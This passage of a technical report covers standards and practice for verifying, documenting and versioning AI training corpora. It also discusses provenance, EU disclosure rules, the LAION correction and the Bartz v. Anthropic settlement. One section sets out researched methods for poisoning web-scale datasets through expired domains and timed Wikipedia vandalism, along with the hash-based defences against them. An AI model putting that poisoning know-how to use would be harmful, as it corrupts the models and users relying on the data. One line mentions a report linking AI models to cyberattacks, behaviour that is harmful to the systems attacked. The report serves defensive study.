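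The corresponding industry standard is late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, formed a joint committee in 2019 to develop it. SAE calls the document ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), show that in August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. Its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A supporting report on use cases should follow by mid-2027.

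EUROCAE (2026) describes the document as the first international standard on best practice for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. Its first issue covers only models trained by supervised learning that do not change in service. For aircraft, it goes no higher than development assurance level C, the middle of five levels, so it excludes functions whose failure could be catastrophic. The committee has therefore limited its method to cases where an error in the data would do less harm.

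ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety for road vehicles, defines a separate lifecycle for datasets that includes a safety analysis, followed by requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Verifying the dataset is therefore a separate step from testing the model.

The ISO/IEC 5259 series is more general, and its second part provides measures of data quality. A measure might be the share of records with no missing values, or the share of correct labels. The series defines quality relative to the organisation's own requirements, so a firm still has to decide what result is good enough. For SMIRK, such a measure could be the percentage of images that show children, but its developers would still have to decide whether 12.5 per cent was sufficient.

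European standards bodies are also drafting prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of datasets, to support the EU's AI Act. The draft's detailed requirements may change before publication. Article 10 of the Act requires the data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the system's purpose. These properties closely resemble those in AMLAS.

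### Four conditions for verifying a dataset

The methods for narrow systems depend on four conditions, which are much harder to meet for web-scale text:

1. **Someone can describe the operating environment.** SMIRK's developers could list the roads, weather, speeds and people it would encounter, and then look for combinations that were missing from the data. Without such a list, a firm can count what it has but cannot tell whether the data is complete.
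2. **Each input has a defined correct output.** For a pedestrian detector, this is a box with a stated tolerance. Specialists may disagree about a retinal image, but they can agree on a procedure for settling the label. Without a definition or a procedure, a label error rate has no meaning.
3. **People can inspect the data.** Most people can see whether a box surrounds a pedestrian, and one person could check 299 images in a day. Other data needs specialists. Inspectors also need to be able to see the kind of fault they are looking for, which is not always possible when someone has tampered with the data.
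4. **The test data is independent of the training data.** Under AMLAS, developers never see the data reserved for the final test. If they did, they could adjust the model until it passed those particular cases without correcting the general weakness.

Independence is a matter of degree. SMIRK's training and test sets contain different simulated people, and different companies built and tested the network. But all the images came from the same simulator, so testing could miss a quirk in how the simulator draws people, like the snow in the wolf photographs.

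## How a web-scale pretraining corpus is made

Developers of a pretraining corpus start with far more text than they want and discard most of it, whereas the developers of the SMIRK pedestrian detector listed the images they needed and then generated them.

Suppose a retired engineer has a web page on how to tell by ear whether a valve is leaking. It has 700 words of advice, a menu, two adverts, her name, and a notice at the bottom that lets anyone copy the text if they credit her. Whether a model trains on her advice depends on a series of programs, and a person is unlikely to look at her page during that process.

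The developers of three open corpora have documented these programs in detail. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes FineWeb, a corpus from the company Hugging Face. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes DCLM-Baseline, a corpus selected from a pool of 240 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes Dolma 3, on which the Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 language models. All three corpora draw mainly or entirely on Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that began in 2007.

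DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6 per cent of its pool. The losses in the other two corpora look like this, with each percentage taken from what the previous step left:

| Step | FineWeb | Dolma 3 (web pages only) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | 96 snapshots | 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots |
| Language and rule-based filters | 36 trillion tokens left | 38.8 billion documents left (85% removed) |
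| Removal of duplicates | 20 trillion tokens left (44% removed) | 9.7 billion documents left (75% removed) |
| Further rules | 15 trillion tokens left (25% removed) | – |
| Selection by quality | 1.3 trillion tokens left, as FineWeb-Edu (91% removed) | 3.15 billion documents left (67% removed) |

### From the crawl to plain text

A crawler is a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches. Common Crawl's crawler stores the engineer's page with its full HTML and a record of the request. Some developers also run their own crawlers. The Allen Institute's crawler collected 238 million PDF files, starting from academic sites. It identified itself, did not bypass paywalls and obeyed robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner tells crawlers which pages not to visit.

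Web crawling roughly corresponds to the activity of acquiring or selecting data in ISO/IEC 5338. Under the standard, an organisation gathers examples that pair an input with an output for a known task, whereas a crawler gathers whatever it can reach and most of the selection happens later, during filtering.

An extraction program then separates the text from the HTML. The standard lists extraction as part of data preparation, and developers do it thoroughly because it affects the model. Common Crawl supplies text that is already extracted, but Penedo and colleagues found too many menus and stock phrases in it. Li and colleagues trained otherwise identical small models on different extractions and averaged their results over 22 tests, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The model trained on Common Crawl's text scored 20.7, and those trained on the output of two other extraction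 programs scored 24.1 and 24.5. Extraction removes the menu and adverts from the engineer's page, and may also remove her name and copying notice.

Next, a small classifier estimates which language the page is in. FineWeb keeps pages that score at least 0.65 for English, and Dolma 3 also keeps only English, so a Portuguese page about the same valves is removed. Removing it fits the first of the standard's five grounds for filtering, that the data is not useful for the model, but only because the developers had already decided which languages the model should learn.

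### Filtering by rule

Rule-based filters remove pages based on features a program can count. Typical rules reject pages from a list of adult sites, very short or very long pages, and pages with many symbols or repetitive text.

Developers used to write such rules after reading samples of the data. Penedo and colleagues tried something more systematic. They computed over 50 statistics for a better and a worse collection of web pages, found 16 thresholds that seemed to separate the two, and trained small models on data filtered by each one. They kept three rules, which remove a page if:

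- at most 12 per cent of its lines end with punctuation;
- at least 10 per cent of its characters are in duplicated lines;
- at least 67 per cent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

Together, the rules removed about 22 per cent of the tokens and raised the average test score by about 1 per cent. They can also remove useful text. For example, if the engineer wrote her advice as a checklist of short lines ("Close the valve", "Listen at the joint"), the third rule would remove it.

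The developers fully carried out two activities in ISO/IEC 5338, first exploring the data and then filtering it. They also followed the standard's advice to automate preparation and make it reusable, since they published their code. The thresholds, which they found by experiment, are knowledge in the sense of clause 6.4.7. The FineWeb team trained more than 70 models while designing the corpus, which took about 80,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors.

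### Removing copies

A program can find identical pages by computing a short code, or hash, from each page's text and comparing the codes. In Dolma 3, this step alone removed 67 per cent of the documents that had passed the earlier filters. But if a plumbing supplier copies an engineer's page and adds its own header, the two pages have different hashes, and finding the copy takes another method.

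The usual one is MinHash. FineWeb's version cuts each page into overlapping sequences of five words and computes 112 numbers from them. If *s* is the similarity of two pages, meaning the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either, then each of the 112 numbers has a probability *s* of being the same for both. The program sorts the numbers into 14 groups of eight and treats the pages as duplicates if all eight match in at least one group. The probability of that is

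1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

This gives about 92 per cent for pages with a similarity of 0.8, 77 per cent for 0.75 and 5 per cent for 0.5. The corpus would therefore almost certainly fail a requirement that no two pages have a similarity above 0.75, even if the program worked as intended. A realistic requirement would state how many near-copies may remain.

Dolma 3's developers also used MinHash, which removed another 23 per cent of documents. They then searched the remaining pages for repeated passages of 500 bytes or more and cut most of the repeats, which removed 14 per cent of the text.

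Removing copies fits the standard's second ground for filtering, that there is more data than necessary. How much is necessary was hard to predict. Penedo and colleagues first removed near-duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once, which left 4 trillion tokens. Models trained on this text did little better than models trained on text with all its copies. To find out why, the team trained one model on the 10 per cent of a 2013 snapshot that had been kept and another on text from the 90 per cent that had been removed. The model trained on removed text did better, because the kept text contained more adverts, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. When the team instead removed duplicates only within each snapshot, 20 trillion tokens remained and the models improved.

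An assessor who checked only for duplicates would have preferred the worse corpus. The requirement to remove as many duplicates as possible was wrong in the same way as the tank controller's limit of 8 bar. The developers found this out only by training models.

### Labels for quality

The corpus itself does not need the standard's labelling activity, because the training target is the next token in the text. That activity does apply to the quality classifier, a program whose scores determine which pages are kept.

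For DCLM-Baseline, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text: sample instructions with answers, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The other half were random web pages, labelled as bad. The team labelled each document by the collection it came from rather than judging it individually, so some excellent web pages were presumably labelled as bad. They then kept the 10 per cent of documents that the classifier scored highest.

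The choice of good examples greatly affects test scores. A model trained on pages selected using Wikipedia articles as the good examples scored 35.7 on the 22 tests, compared with 41.0 when the instructions and forum posts were used. The team also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in identifying good training data. This casts some doubt on the recommendation in ISO/IEC 5338 to use labellers who are competent in the subject. But the finding concerns test scores, and people may still be much better at judging whether a page is accurate or harmful.

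To make FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, the developers had Meta's Llama 3 language model rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They used 410,000 of these ratings to train a classifier that takes much less compute to run, applied it to all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, and kept the pages that scored at least 3.

On the other 50,000 pages, the classifier achieved an F1 score of 82 per cent. F1 combines the share of selected pages that Llama 3 had rated at least 3 with the share of pages rated at least 3 that the classifier selected. The score therefore measures how well the classifier imitates Llama 3, not whether Llama 3's ratings were right.

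The stronger evidence for the labelling tool is indirect. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of ordinary FineWeb raised a model's score from 33 to 37 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects, and from 46 to 57 per cent on ARC, a set of science questions. The developers validated the tool, as the standard recommends, but they did so by measuring its effect on a model.

The labels also changed the corpus's mix of topics. FineWeb-Edu has more on education, history and politics than FineWeb, and less on business, law, entertainment and travel. The developers had instructed Llama 3 to focus on school-level knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages. The engineer's page might well lose points because it was written for technicians.

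Data quality analysis is therefore the activity that changes most. Under ISO/IEC 5338, an organisation checks whether its data is representative of the conditions of use. The developers of these corpora have no description of those conditions, so they check whether a small model trained on the data scores better on public tests. A fault that those tests do not measure can easily go undetected at every step.

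### Mixing sources

Web pages make up 76 per cent of the final Dolma 3 mix of 5.93 trillion tokens. Academic PDFs make up 14 per cent, code 7 per cent and mathematical web pages 3 per cent. Scientific papers from arXiv make up just under 1 per cent, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks only 0.04 per cent.

Some of this text appears several times. Dolma 3 had only 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, which its developers repeated to reach 152 billion. They also repeated good web pages, dividing the web text into 24 topics with 20 quality levels each and setting how often to use each of the 480 parts. In their example, they leave out the worst 40 per cent of a topic and use the best 5 per cent seven times.

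To choose the proportions, they trained many models of 30 million weights, each on a different mix. From the results, they estimated how any other mix would perform and searched for the best one. Test models with a billion weights did better on average when trained on the chosen web mix than on the natural proportions, though they did worse on 13 of 54 tasks.

ISO/IEC 5338 includes merging in data preparation. Dolma 3's developers also merged data, but they chose the proportions through experiments on small models rather than from the expected conditions of use. The Dolma 3 web text was unfinished when this work began, so they used DCLM-Baseline instead and assumed that the results would also apply to it.

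Some evidence supports the related assumption that results from small models predict results from large ones. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of selecting data at several model sizes. The results for models with 7 billion weights had a correlation of 0.84 with those for models with 412 million, and 0.98 with those for models with 2.8 billion. They did not test models with more than 7 billion weights.

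Merging can also bring duplicates back. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a mix of about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80 per cent of it from the web, that includes both DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu. Its developers relied on the original teams' filtering and did not look for overlaps between the two corpora, which come from the same archive, so the engineer's page could be in the mix twice. In terms of the acquisition process, the developers accepted two datasets from suppliers after very few checks of their own.

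### Text written by models

After pretraining, the Allen Institute gave Olmo 3 a shorter second run called midtraining, on 100 billion tokens of more selective data. The developers classify about 58 per cent of this data as synthetic, meaning that a program, usually another language model, wrote or rewrote it. The synthetic data includes mathematics problems, code, questions and answers, and worked reasoning from models such as Google's Gemini. Because pretraining used far more data, the synthetic text in midtraining makes up about 1 per cent of the two runs combined.

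The French company PleIAs has gone much further with SYNTH, an entirely synthetic corpus that models generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles (*It's All Training*, 2026). Training on SYNTH replaces the usual sequence of training steps with a single one. The developers report that their models are competitive with others of similar size after training on 10 to 140 times fewer tokens. The evidence so far is for small models. If the result holds for much larger ones, a developer could specify its corpus in advance, in roughly the way SMIRK's developers did, instead of filtering the web.

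The closest match in ISO/IEC 5338 is data augmentation, and the standard's example is rotating images. Rotating a picture of a wolf leaves its label correct. A model that turns the engineer's page into 20 questions and answers may get some of the answers wrong, and those errors will pass the filters because the text is fluent. Generating text is therefore a much riskier form of augmentation than the drafters seem to have had in mind, and it needs its own accuracy check.

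### What survives of a page's provenance

The standard lists four things to understand about training data in case a problem arises: its source, how it was processed, its owner and its rationale. For the engineer's page, the web address gives the source, and a developer that keeps its code can reconstruct the processing. The rationale is usually that the page passed a series of thresholds. The owner is the hardest of the four to establish, as with most web text.

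Several steps then make the record worse:

- **Extraction** can remove the author's name and the copying notice, which often look like the stock text that the program is designed to delete.
- **Rules** can delete legal terms directly. FineWeb uses a rule from an older corpus, C4, that drops lines with statements about terms of use or cookies.
- **Removal of duplicates** may keep the wrong copy. FineWeb keeps one page at random from each group of near-duplicates, and Dolma 3 keeps the one with the latest crawl date. If the plumbing supplier's copy is newer, Dolma 3 records the supplier's address and the engineer disappears.
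- **Merging** hides the sources of the sources. One part of the OPEN-1B mix is itself a combination of three collections of papers, web pages and code.

Licences have a similar problem. Hugging Face released FineWeb under an open licence, but it did not write the pages and cannot license them on their authors' behalf. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a Brazilian-Portuguese corpus of about 20 billion tokens whose developers chose better provenance over scale. They used only three sources and listed a licence for each, but 73 per cent of the text comes from a larger web corpus. For most of the text, the listed licence is therefore again the one for the collection rather than for the individual pages.

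The same corpus name can refer to different releases. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) gives FineWeb's size as more than 18.5 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion in 2024. *OPEN-1B* reports keeping about a quarter of FineWeb-Edu by requiring a score of at least 3, but the 2024 version already applied that threshold, so OPEN-1B's developers presumably started from a version with a lower threshold. A lineage record therefore needs to identify the exact release, which is a matter for configuration management.

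A record for a synthetic passage in SYNTH could name the Wikipedia article it was based on and the model that wrote it, which is more than most web pages offer. But the model's wording also depends on its own training data. FineWeb-Edu has a similar dependence, although people wrote most of its pages, because Llama 3 was used to identify which pages were educational. Meta has not published Llama 3's training data, so part of FineWeb-Edu's history can't be examined even though the corpus itself is open.

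Model-written text is also spreading on the web, usually without a label. The DCLM pool stops before 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, so it should contain little such text. Dolma 3's snapshots run to the end of 2024, and nobody can reliably tell how many of its pages were written by people.

Corpus developers only partly carry out the last of the standard's activities, protecting sensitive data. FineWeb's public release masks email and IP addresses. The Allen Institute went further with its PDFs, using two of Google's Gemma models to find documents that contained personal details and were not meant for publication. A conference paper listing its authors' employers could therefore stay in the corpus, even though a bank statement with the same details would be removed. This filter removed 4.9 per cent of the PDFs remaining at that point.

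### What closed developers disclose

All the figures above come from open projects. Outsiders know much less about the corpora behind frontier models. Penedo and colleagues describe methods of preparing pretraining data as "closely guarded trade secrets". Li and colleagues note that even companies that release their models' weights, such as Meta and Mistral, describe the data only in broad terms, if at all.

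Some older disclosures show the same steps. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three points, so readers' votes served as quality labels. For GPT-3, it filtered Common Crawl with a classifier and removed near-duplicates with MinHash. Meta and Microsoft later used model-generated labels to select educational text for Llama 3 and Phi-3. OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own crawlers.

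Frontier developers probably still crawl, extract, filter, deduplicate and mix text. The open corpora do not show what thresholds and proportions these developers use, or how much licensed, private or synthetic text they add. For instance, an estimate that a closed developer discards 98 per cent of what it crawls would be a guess.

European law should eventually narrow this gap. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the AI Act has since 2 August 2025 required developers of general-purpose models to do four things:

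1. prepare technical documentation;
2. give companies that build on the model information about its capabilities and limits;
3. adopt a policy for respecting copyright;
4. publish a summary of the content used for training.

Models already on the market have a transitional period. Some open-source models are exempt from parts of the documentation, but their developers must still publish the summary.

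Only the summary is made public, and it must follow a European Commission template. The technical documentation goes to the Commission's AI Office on request. Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* outlines a voluntary code that includes a standard form for this documentation. Developers who sign the code agree to complete the documentation before releasing a model, keep old versions, and generally answer requests within 14 days. These practices are useful for tracking provenance, but the four duties concern disclosure and copyright. Unlike Article 10's rules for high-risk systems, they do not require the data to be representative or free of errors.

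Compliance has been poor among the largest developers. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, assessed five published summaries in March 2026. Four passed, including Hugging Face's for SmolLM and the one for the Swiss model Apertus, while Microsoft's for Phi failed. They found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Small teams published adequate summaries, so the cost of writing one is not a convincing excuse for the developers that didn't.

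The Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. Later that month, it sent its first formal requests for information, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests concerned safety and security. Mondaq reports that the other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) gives "more than thirty" as the total for both sets, so the number of companies without a summary is uncertain.

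The Commission did not name the recipients of its requests. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients, but it linked the requests to cyberattacks by their models, so it does not establish whether either company was asked about its training data. By October, the Commission was reviewing the replies. Arab 48 stresses that a request does not in itself prove a violation. If the Commission finds one, the fine can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

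## Keeping a training corpus under configuration management

If a developer records only that it trained a model on FineWeb, which exists in several releases, nobody can later work out which documents the model was trained on. Configuration management prevents this problem for source code and design documents, and a developer can apply many of the same methods to a web-scale corpus with little effort. Configuration management becomes difficult when the law requires the developer to delete some of the data, or when an outsider wants proof that the model was trained on the recorded corpus.

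### Clause 6.3.5 of ISO/IEC 5338

The configuration management clause of ISO/IEC 5338 repeats the text of the two older standards and refers readers to ISO's *Quality management — Guidelines for configuration management* (2017), which applies to products and services "from concept to disposal". The clause adds one activity, introduced by "shall", which is automatically returning to an earlier model when a new one performs badly. But in the wording reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, such a process "can be used", so it is unclear whether an organisation must have one.

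The guidance lists what needs configuration management in an AI system besides ordinary software: the rules, weights or parameters that make up the model, the documentation, the data and the metadata. For machine learning, it says managing the model together with its training data "can be beneficial", because people can then trace the model's history for an audit and repeat experiments. Recording the link between a dataset and a model is therefore optional, which is a weak provision for language models. Without a record that a model was trained on a particular corpus, people can learn little about one from the other, however carefully both are stored.

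Under another, firmer sentence, the data used to build and test the model "are placed under configuration management" where an organisation continuously monitors and maintains its system in service. This seems to cover frontier developers, who monitor their models in use, but an assessor would struggle to enforce it because it contains neither "shall" nor "should".

According to the standard, datasets can be very large and are usually kept in separate systems from the code. Teams may therefore compromise on keeping older data for rollback, for example by retaining versions for less time than is normal for software.

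The clause also warns that a version number no longer guarantees how a system will behave, since copies of the same configuration can behave differently. This is clearest for systems that keep learning after deployment. Copies of a language model can also produce different outputs, because the program usually chooses each token partly at random. *Statement 7*, Australian government guidance on version control for AI, suggests using metadata to mark states in which outputs can vary although the core functions have not changed. It lists appeals, court cases and audits among the reasons for keeping good version records.

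### Identifying a corpus by its hash

SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any length into a code of 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same code, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code, so the code can identify the file exactly.

Size is no obstacle. At about 4 bytes of text per token, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens takes up

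15 × 10¹² × 4 bytes = 60 terabytes

which fits on three 20-terabyte disks. A processor core that hashes 1 gigabyte a second needs 60,000 seconds, or about 17 hours. A hundred cores working in parallel need ten minutes. Even the DCLM pool of 240 trillion tokens would take one core only about 11 days, though storing its 960 terabytes of text costs more. Successive versions of a corpus usually share most of their documents, so a developer can store each document once and let every version refer to it by its hash.

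A single hash of the whole corpus would show that something had changed without showing where. A hash tree solves this. For four documents A, B, C and D, the developer hashes each one, joins the codes in pairs and hashes each pair, then joins and hashes the results:

root = H( H( H(A), H(B) ), H( H(C), H(D) ) )

The final hash, called the root, identifies all four documents and their order. To show that C is in the corpus, the developer reveals C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. Anyone can then recompute the root without seeing A, B or D, and compare it with the recorded one.

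The method scales well. The web part of Dolma 3 had 3.15 billion documents after selection. A tree over that many documents has 32 levels, so proving that a page is included takes 32 hashes, or about 1 kilobyte. Replacing a page requires recomputing only the hashes on the path from that page to the root. The document hashes take up about 100 gigabytes in total.

The root identifies the finished text but does not record how the developer made it or used it. To reconstruct the corpus or the training run, a developer has to fix several other things:

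| Item | Why its version matters |
|---|---|
| Source material, such as crawl snapshots and licensed collections | Any attempt to rebuild the corpus starts from it |
| Extraction and filter code, with thresholds | A different threshold keeps different pages |
| Quality classifiers, their training examples and any model that rated those examples | FineWeb-Edu's selection depends on ratings by Llama 3 |
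| Random choices | FineWeb keeps a random page from each group of near-duplicates, so a second run may keep others |
| Source mix and repeats | Dolma 3 uses some pages several times, which a list of distinct pages does not show |
| Tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens | The same text can become different tokens |
| Data order | Training on the same batches in a different order gives different weights |
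| Models that generated synthetic text, with their instructions and settings | Another model, or the same one with other settings, writes different text |

Some of these items belong to other companies. If a developer generates text with a model available only through another company's service, that company may change or withdraw the model. The developer should therefore keep the generated text, since the instructions alone may not be enough to reproduce it.

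A developer can rebuild a corpus exactly, but training on it again often gives only approximately the same weights, even with every other item fixed. Processors round numbers, and when thousands of them add the same numbers in a different order, the rounding errors differ.

### Why a list of web addresses is not a baseline

A baseline must be a fixed version, but many image datasets are not fixed. Their maintainers publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, and each user downloads the images separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) attributes this practice to storage costs, privacy concerns and copyright. The list stays the same, but whoever controls an address can replace the image at any time. Two teams that download the same dataset a year apart may therefore train on different images.

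Expired domain names make this a security problem, because anyone who rents a lapsed domain can decide what its old addresses return. Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets in 2022 and found that between 0.29 and 6.48 per cent of the images were on expired domains. The three oldest datasets had the highest shares. COYO-700M already had dead addresses on its release day, because its maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting it. At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M would have cost no more than 60 dollars a year.

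To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the team rented some of the expired domains and logged the requests, answering each one with an error message. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have altered. They also looked for signs that somebody had already altered the data this way, and found none.

Harmless changes are much more common. By August 2022, nine months after the release of LAION-400M, about 183 million of its 408 million images no longer closely matched the originals. Website owners resize pictures, recompress them or replace them with better copies.

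The team's main defence is to publish a SHA-256 hash of each image with its address. The user's program hashes whatever it downloads and discards anything that does not match. This blocks later replacements, but it also discards images that have changed harmlessly. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset called CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million, a third of the dataset, matched their original hashes. Perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes a picture, would keep more images, but an attacker can design a malicious image that still matches.

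A hash is useful only if it covers the right content and someone checks it. LAION-5B, a much larger dataset from the makers of LAION-400M, at first had hashes of each image's address and caption, so a changed image could go undetected. Two older collections of faces had image hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets added image hashes. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to the most widely used download program. Three large datasets released after the first version of their paper still had no image hashes.

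Hashing cannot detect content that was already bad when the maintainer hashed it. Wikipedia, which many text corpora include, publishes complete copies of its articles on a regular schedule. If someone vandalises an article just before it is copied, the vandalism stays in that copy even if moderators remove it from the live site minutes later, and the copy still matches its hash. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who predicted the timing could have altered 6.5 per cent of English articles in one copy, though they expected Wikipedia's limits on editing to prevent anything on that scale.

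Wikipedia could defend against this with a better approval step, holding each copy for a day and applying moderators' corrections before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50 to 90 per cent. The copy would then be closer to a baseline, because someone would have reviewed it before it was frozen.

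Developers of text corpora can fix a version and hash it more easily than users of image lists can, because they have the content itself. Common Crawl stores the text of the pages it visits, FineWeb and Dolma 3 distribute text as well as addresses, and a frontier developer with its own crawler has the files. Approval is harder because nobody can read billions of documents, so the approver has to rely on the filter code, test results and samples. A useful baseline record would list that evidence along with the root hash.

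### Changing a corpus after release

The non-profit LAION had to make a major correction to LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.8 billion image links with captions that it had collected from Common Crawl. On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to confirmed or likely child sexual abuse material. LAION pointed out that the dataset contained only links and that it had filtered them before release, but the filters had missed the links Thiel reported.

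LAION withdrew the dataset the same day, deleted the copies it could reach and urged users to delete theirs or remove the suspect links. In its account of the repair, LAION (2024) complains that it first heard of the findings from a journalist, one day before publication. It argues that researchers should warn a dataset's maintainers first, as is usual for security faults. A change control procedure therefore needs a way for outsiders to report problems, and someone with authority to withdraw a release.

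The corrected version, Re-LAION-5B, appeared on 30 August 2024. Two child protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, supplied 16.2 million hashes of known illegal images or their addresses, and Thiel supplied more. LAION compared these with hashes of its own listed images, so nobody there had to open an image. It removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008, though some of the links removed were probably dead by then.

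LAION already had the hashes because it had computed them in 2023, in response to the poisoning study by Carlini and colleagues, to protect against replaced images. They proved just as useful for finding illegal images, which is a good argument for hashing a corpus before anyone knows what the hashes will be needed for.

The choice of hash function matters more for checking that an image has not changed than for finding copies of known images. LAION used MD5 and SHA-1 for the comparison, two older functions for which researchers have constructed pairs of different files with the same hash. Both work well for finding exact copies, but they give weaker protection against an attacker who controls an image before the maintainer lists it, because the attacker can prepare a second image with the same hash and swap it in later.

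The correction also had to reach people who already held the old dataset. They can compare their version with the new one and delete every entry that is no longer there. The list of deletions in an ordinary change record would have been a directory of illegal material. LAION avoided this by also removing tens of millions of other entries that a classifier and keyword filters had marked as suspicious, so that the few thousand dangerous links are hidden among them.

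None of this changed the models already trained on LAION-5B. Thiel's report therefore recommended that developers withdraw image generators trained on the dataset and stop distributing them where feasible, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The article also says that Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, from Hugging Face. This ended one source of new downloads but did not affect copies already on people's computers.

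LAION could not list the affected models because anyone could download its dataset. A closed developer can, provided that it has recorded which version of the corpus it used for each model. Suppose the retired engineer asks a developer to remove her page about leaking valves. The developer would need to:

1. find the page, its near-duplicates and any synthetic text that a model wrote from it;
2. approve the removal and record the reason;
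3. delete the text, compute a new root and give the corpus a new version number;
4. list the models trained on the old version;
5. decide what to do about each of them.

The fifth step is the hardest, because retraining a frontier model from scratch to remove one page is hardly realistic. The developer might instead train the model further to suppress what it learned from the page, block outputs that repeat it, or leave the page out of the next model's training data. Only retraining without the page ensures that it had no influence on the weights. Even then, the two models are hard to compare, because a training program usually joins documents end to end and cuts the result into pieces of equal length, so removing one page can shift everything after it.

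A developer might reasonably collect such requests and apply them together before the next training run. In the meantime, the records have to show that the model in service was trained on the old corpus, because no model has yet been trained on the corrected version.

### Keeping data and deleting it

ISO/IEC 5338's reason for keeping older data is to allow a return to an earlier version. For a language model, this reason is weaker than it looks, because the developer can go back to an old model by loading its weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, compared with 60 terabytes for the corpus. People still need the training text to rebuild the model or investigate what it learned.

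The reasons for deletion can be much stronger. In some circumstances, European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased. A copyright owner may win a claim or withdraw a licence. And a developer that discovers child sexual abuse material cannot keep it in an archive for later audits.

*Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US class action by authors, involved both duties. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had downloaded books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. It agreed to pay at least 1.5 billion dollars in the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025). The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), filed on 20 July in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a total of 482,460 covered works and a payment of about 3,000 dollars per work before costs and fees.

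Anthropic also has to destroy the original downloads and any copies made from them, according to *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a summary by Lieff Cabraser, one of the authors' law firms. *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit* mentions an exception for scanned copies. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* gives the deadline as 30 days after final judgment, with written certification. But the duty to destroy begins only after any court orders to preserve evidence have expired, so a company may have to keep files as evidence during a lawsuit and destroy them afterwards.

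These terms cover files. Lieff Cabraser reports that Anthropic certified in the agreement that it had not used material from the two libraries in any commercial model, in which case no commercial model would need correcting.

An outsider would find this very hard to check. The certificate is a claim that none of the 482,460 books reached the training data of any model on sale. Once the files are gone, nobody can compare them with those corpora, so the evidence would have to come from records, such as hashes of the downloaded books and a full inventory of the corpus behind each commercial model. The court noted that both sides went through extensive disclosure of evidence before they settled, so the authors' lawyers had better access than most outsiders.

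The question could arise again, for example if a model reproduces a passage from a novel and one side in the dispute wants to know whether the novel was in the training data. Under the agreement, authors gave up claims about Anthropic's past copying of the listed works and past training on them, but kept any claims about its models' output and about its conduct after 25 August 2025. The agreement does not license future training.

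One record will survive, the "Works List" defined in the agreement, which gives each book's title, author, publisher, copyright registration number, and ISBN or Amazon number. The list identifies books rather than files, so it cannot show whether a download was complete, how many copies Anthropic had, or what errors the text contained. It also leaves out books that did not meet the conditions for the class action, such as those whose owners had not registered them in time.

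### Whether a hash and a record can replace deleted data

A developer that has to delete a document can often keep its hash, its source, the dates on which it acquired and removed the text, and a list of the models trained on it. How much this helps depends on the question someone asks later:

| Later question | With only the hash and the record |
|---|---|
| Is this surviving file identical to the deleted one? | Yes or no, with near certainty |
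| Was the deleted file on a new list of known illegal files? | Answerable if the list uses the same hash function |
| Was an edited copy of this page in the corpus? | Answerable only if the developer also kept similarity codes, such as those from MinHash |
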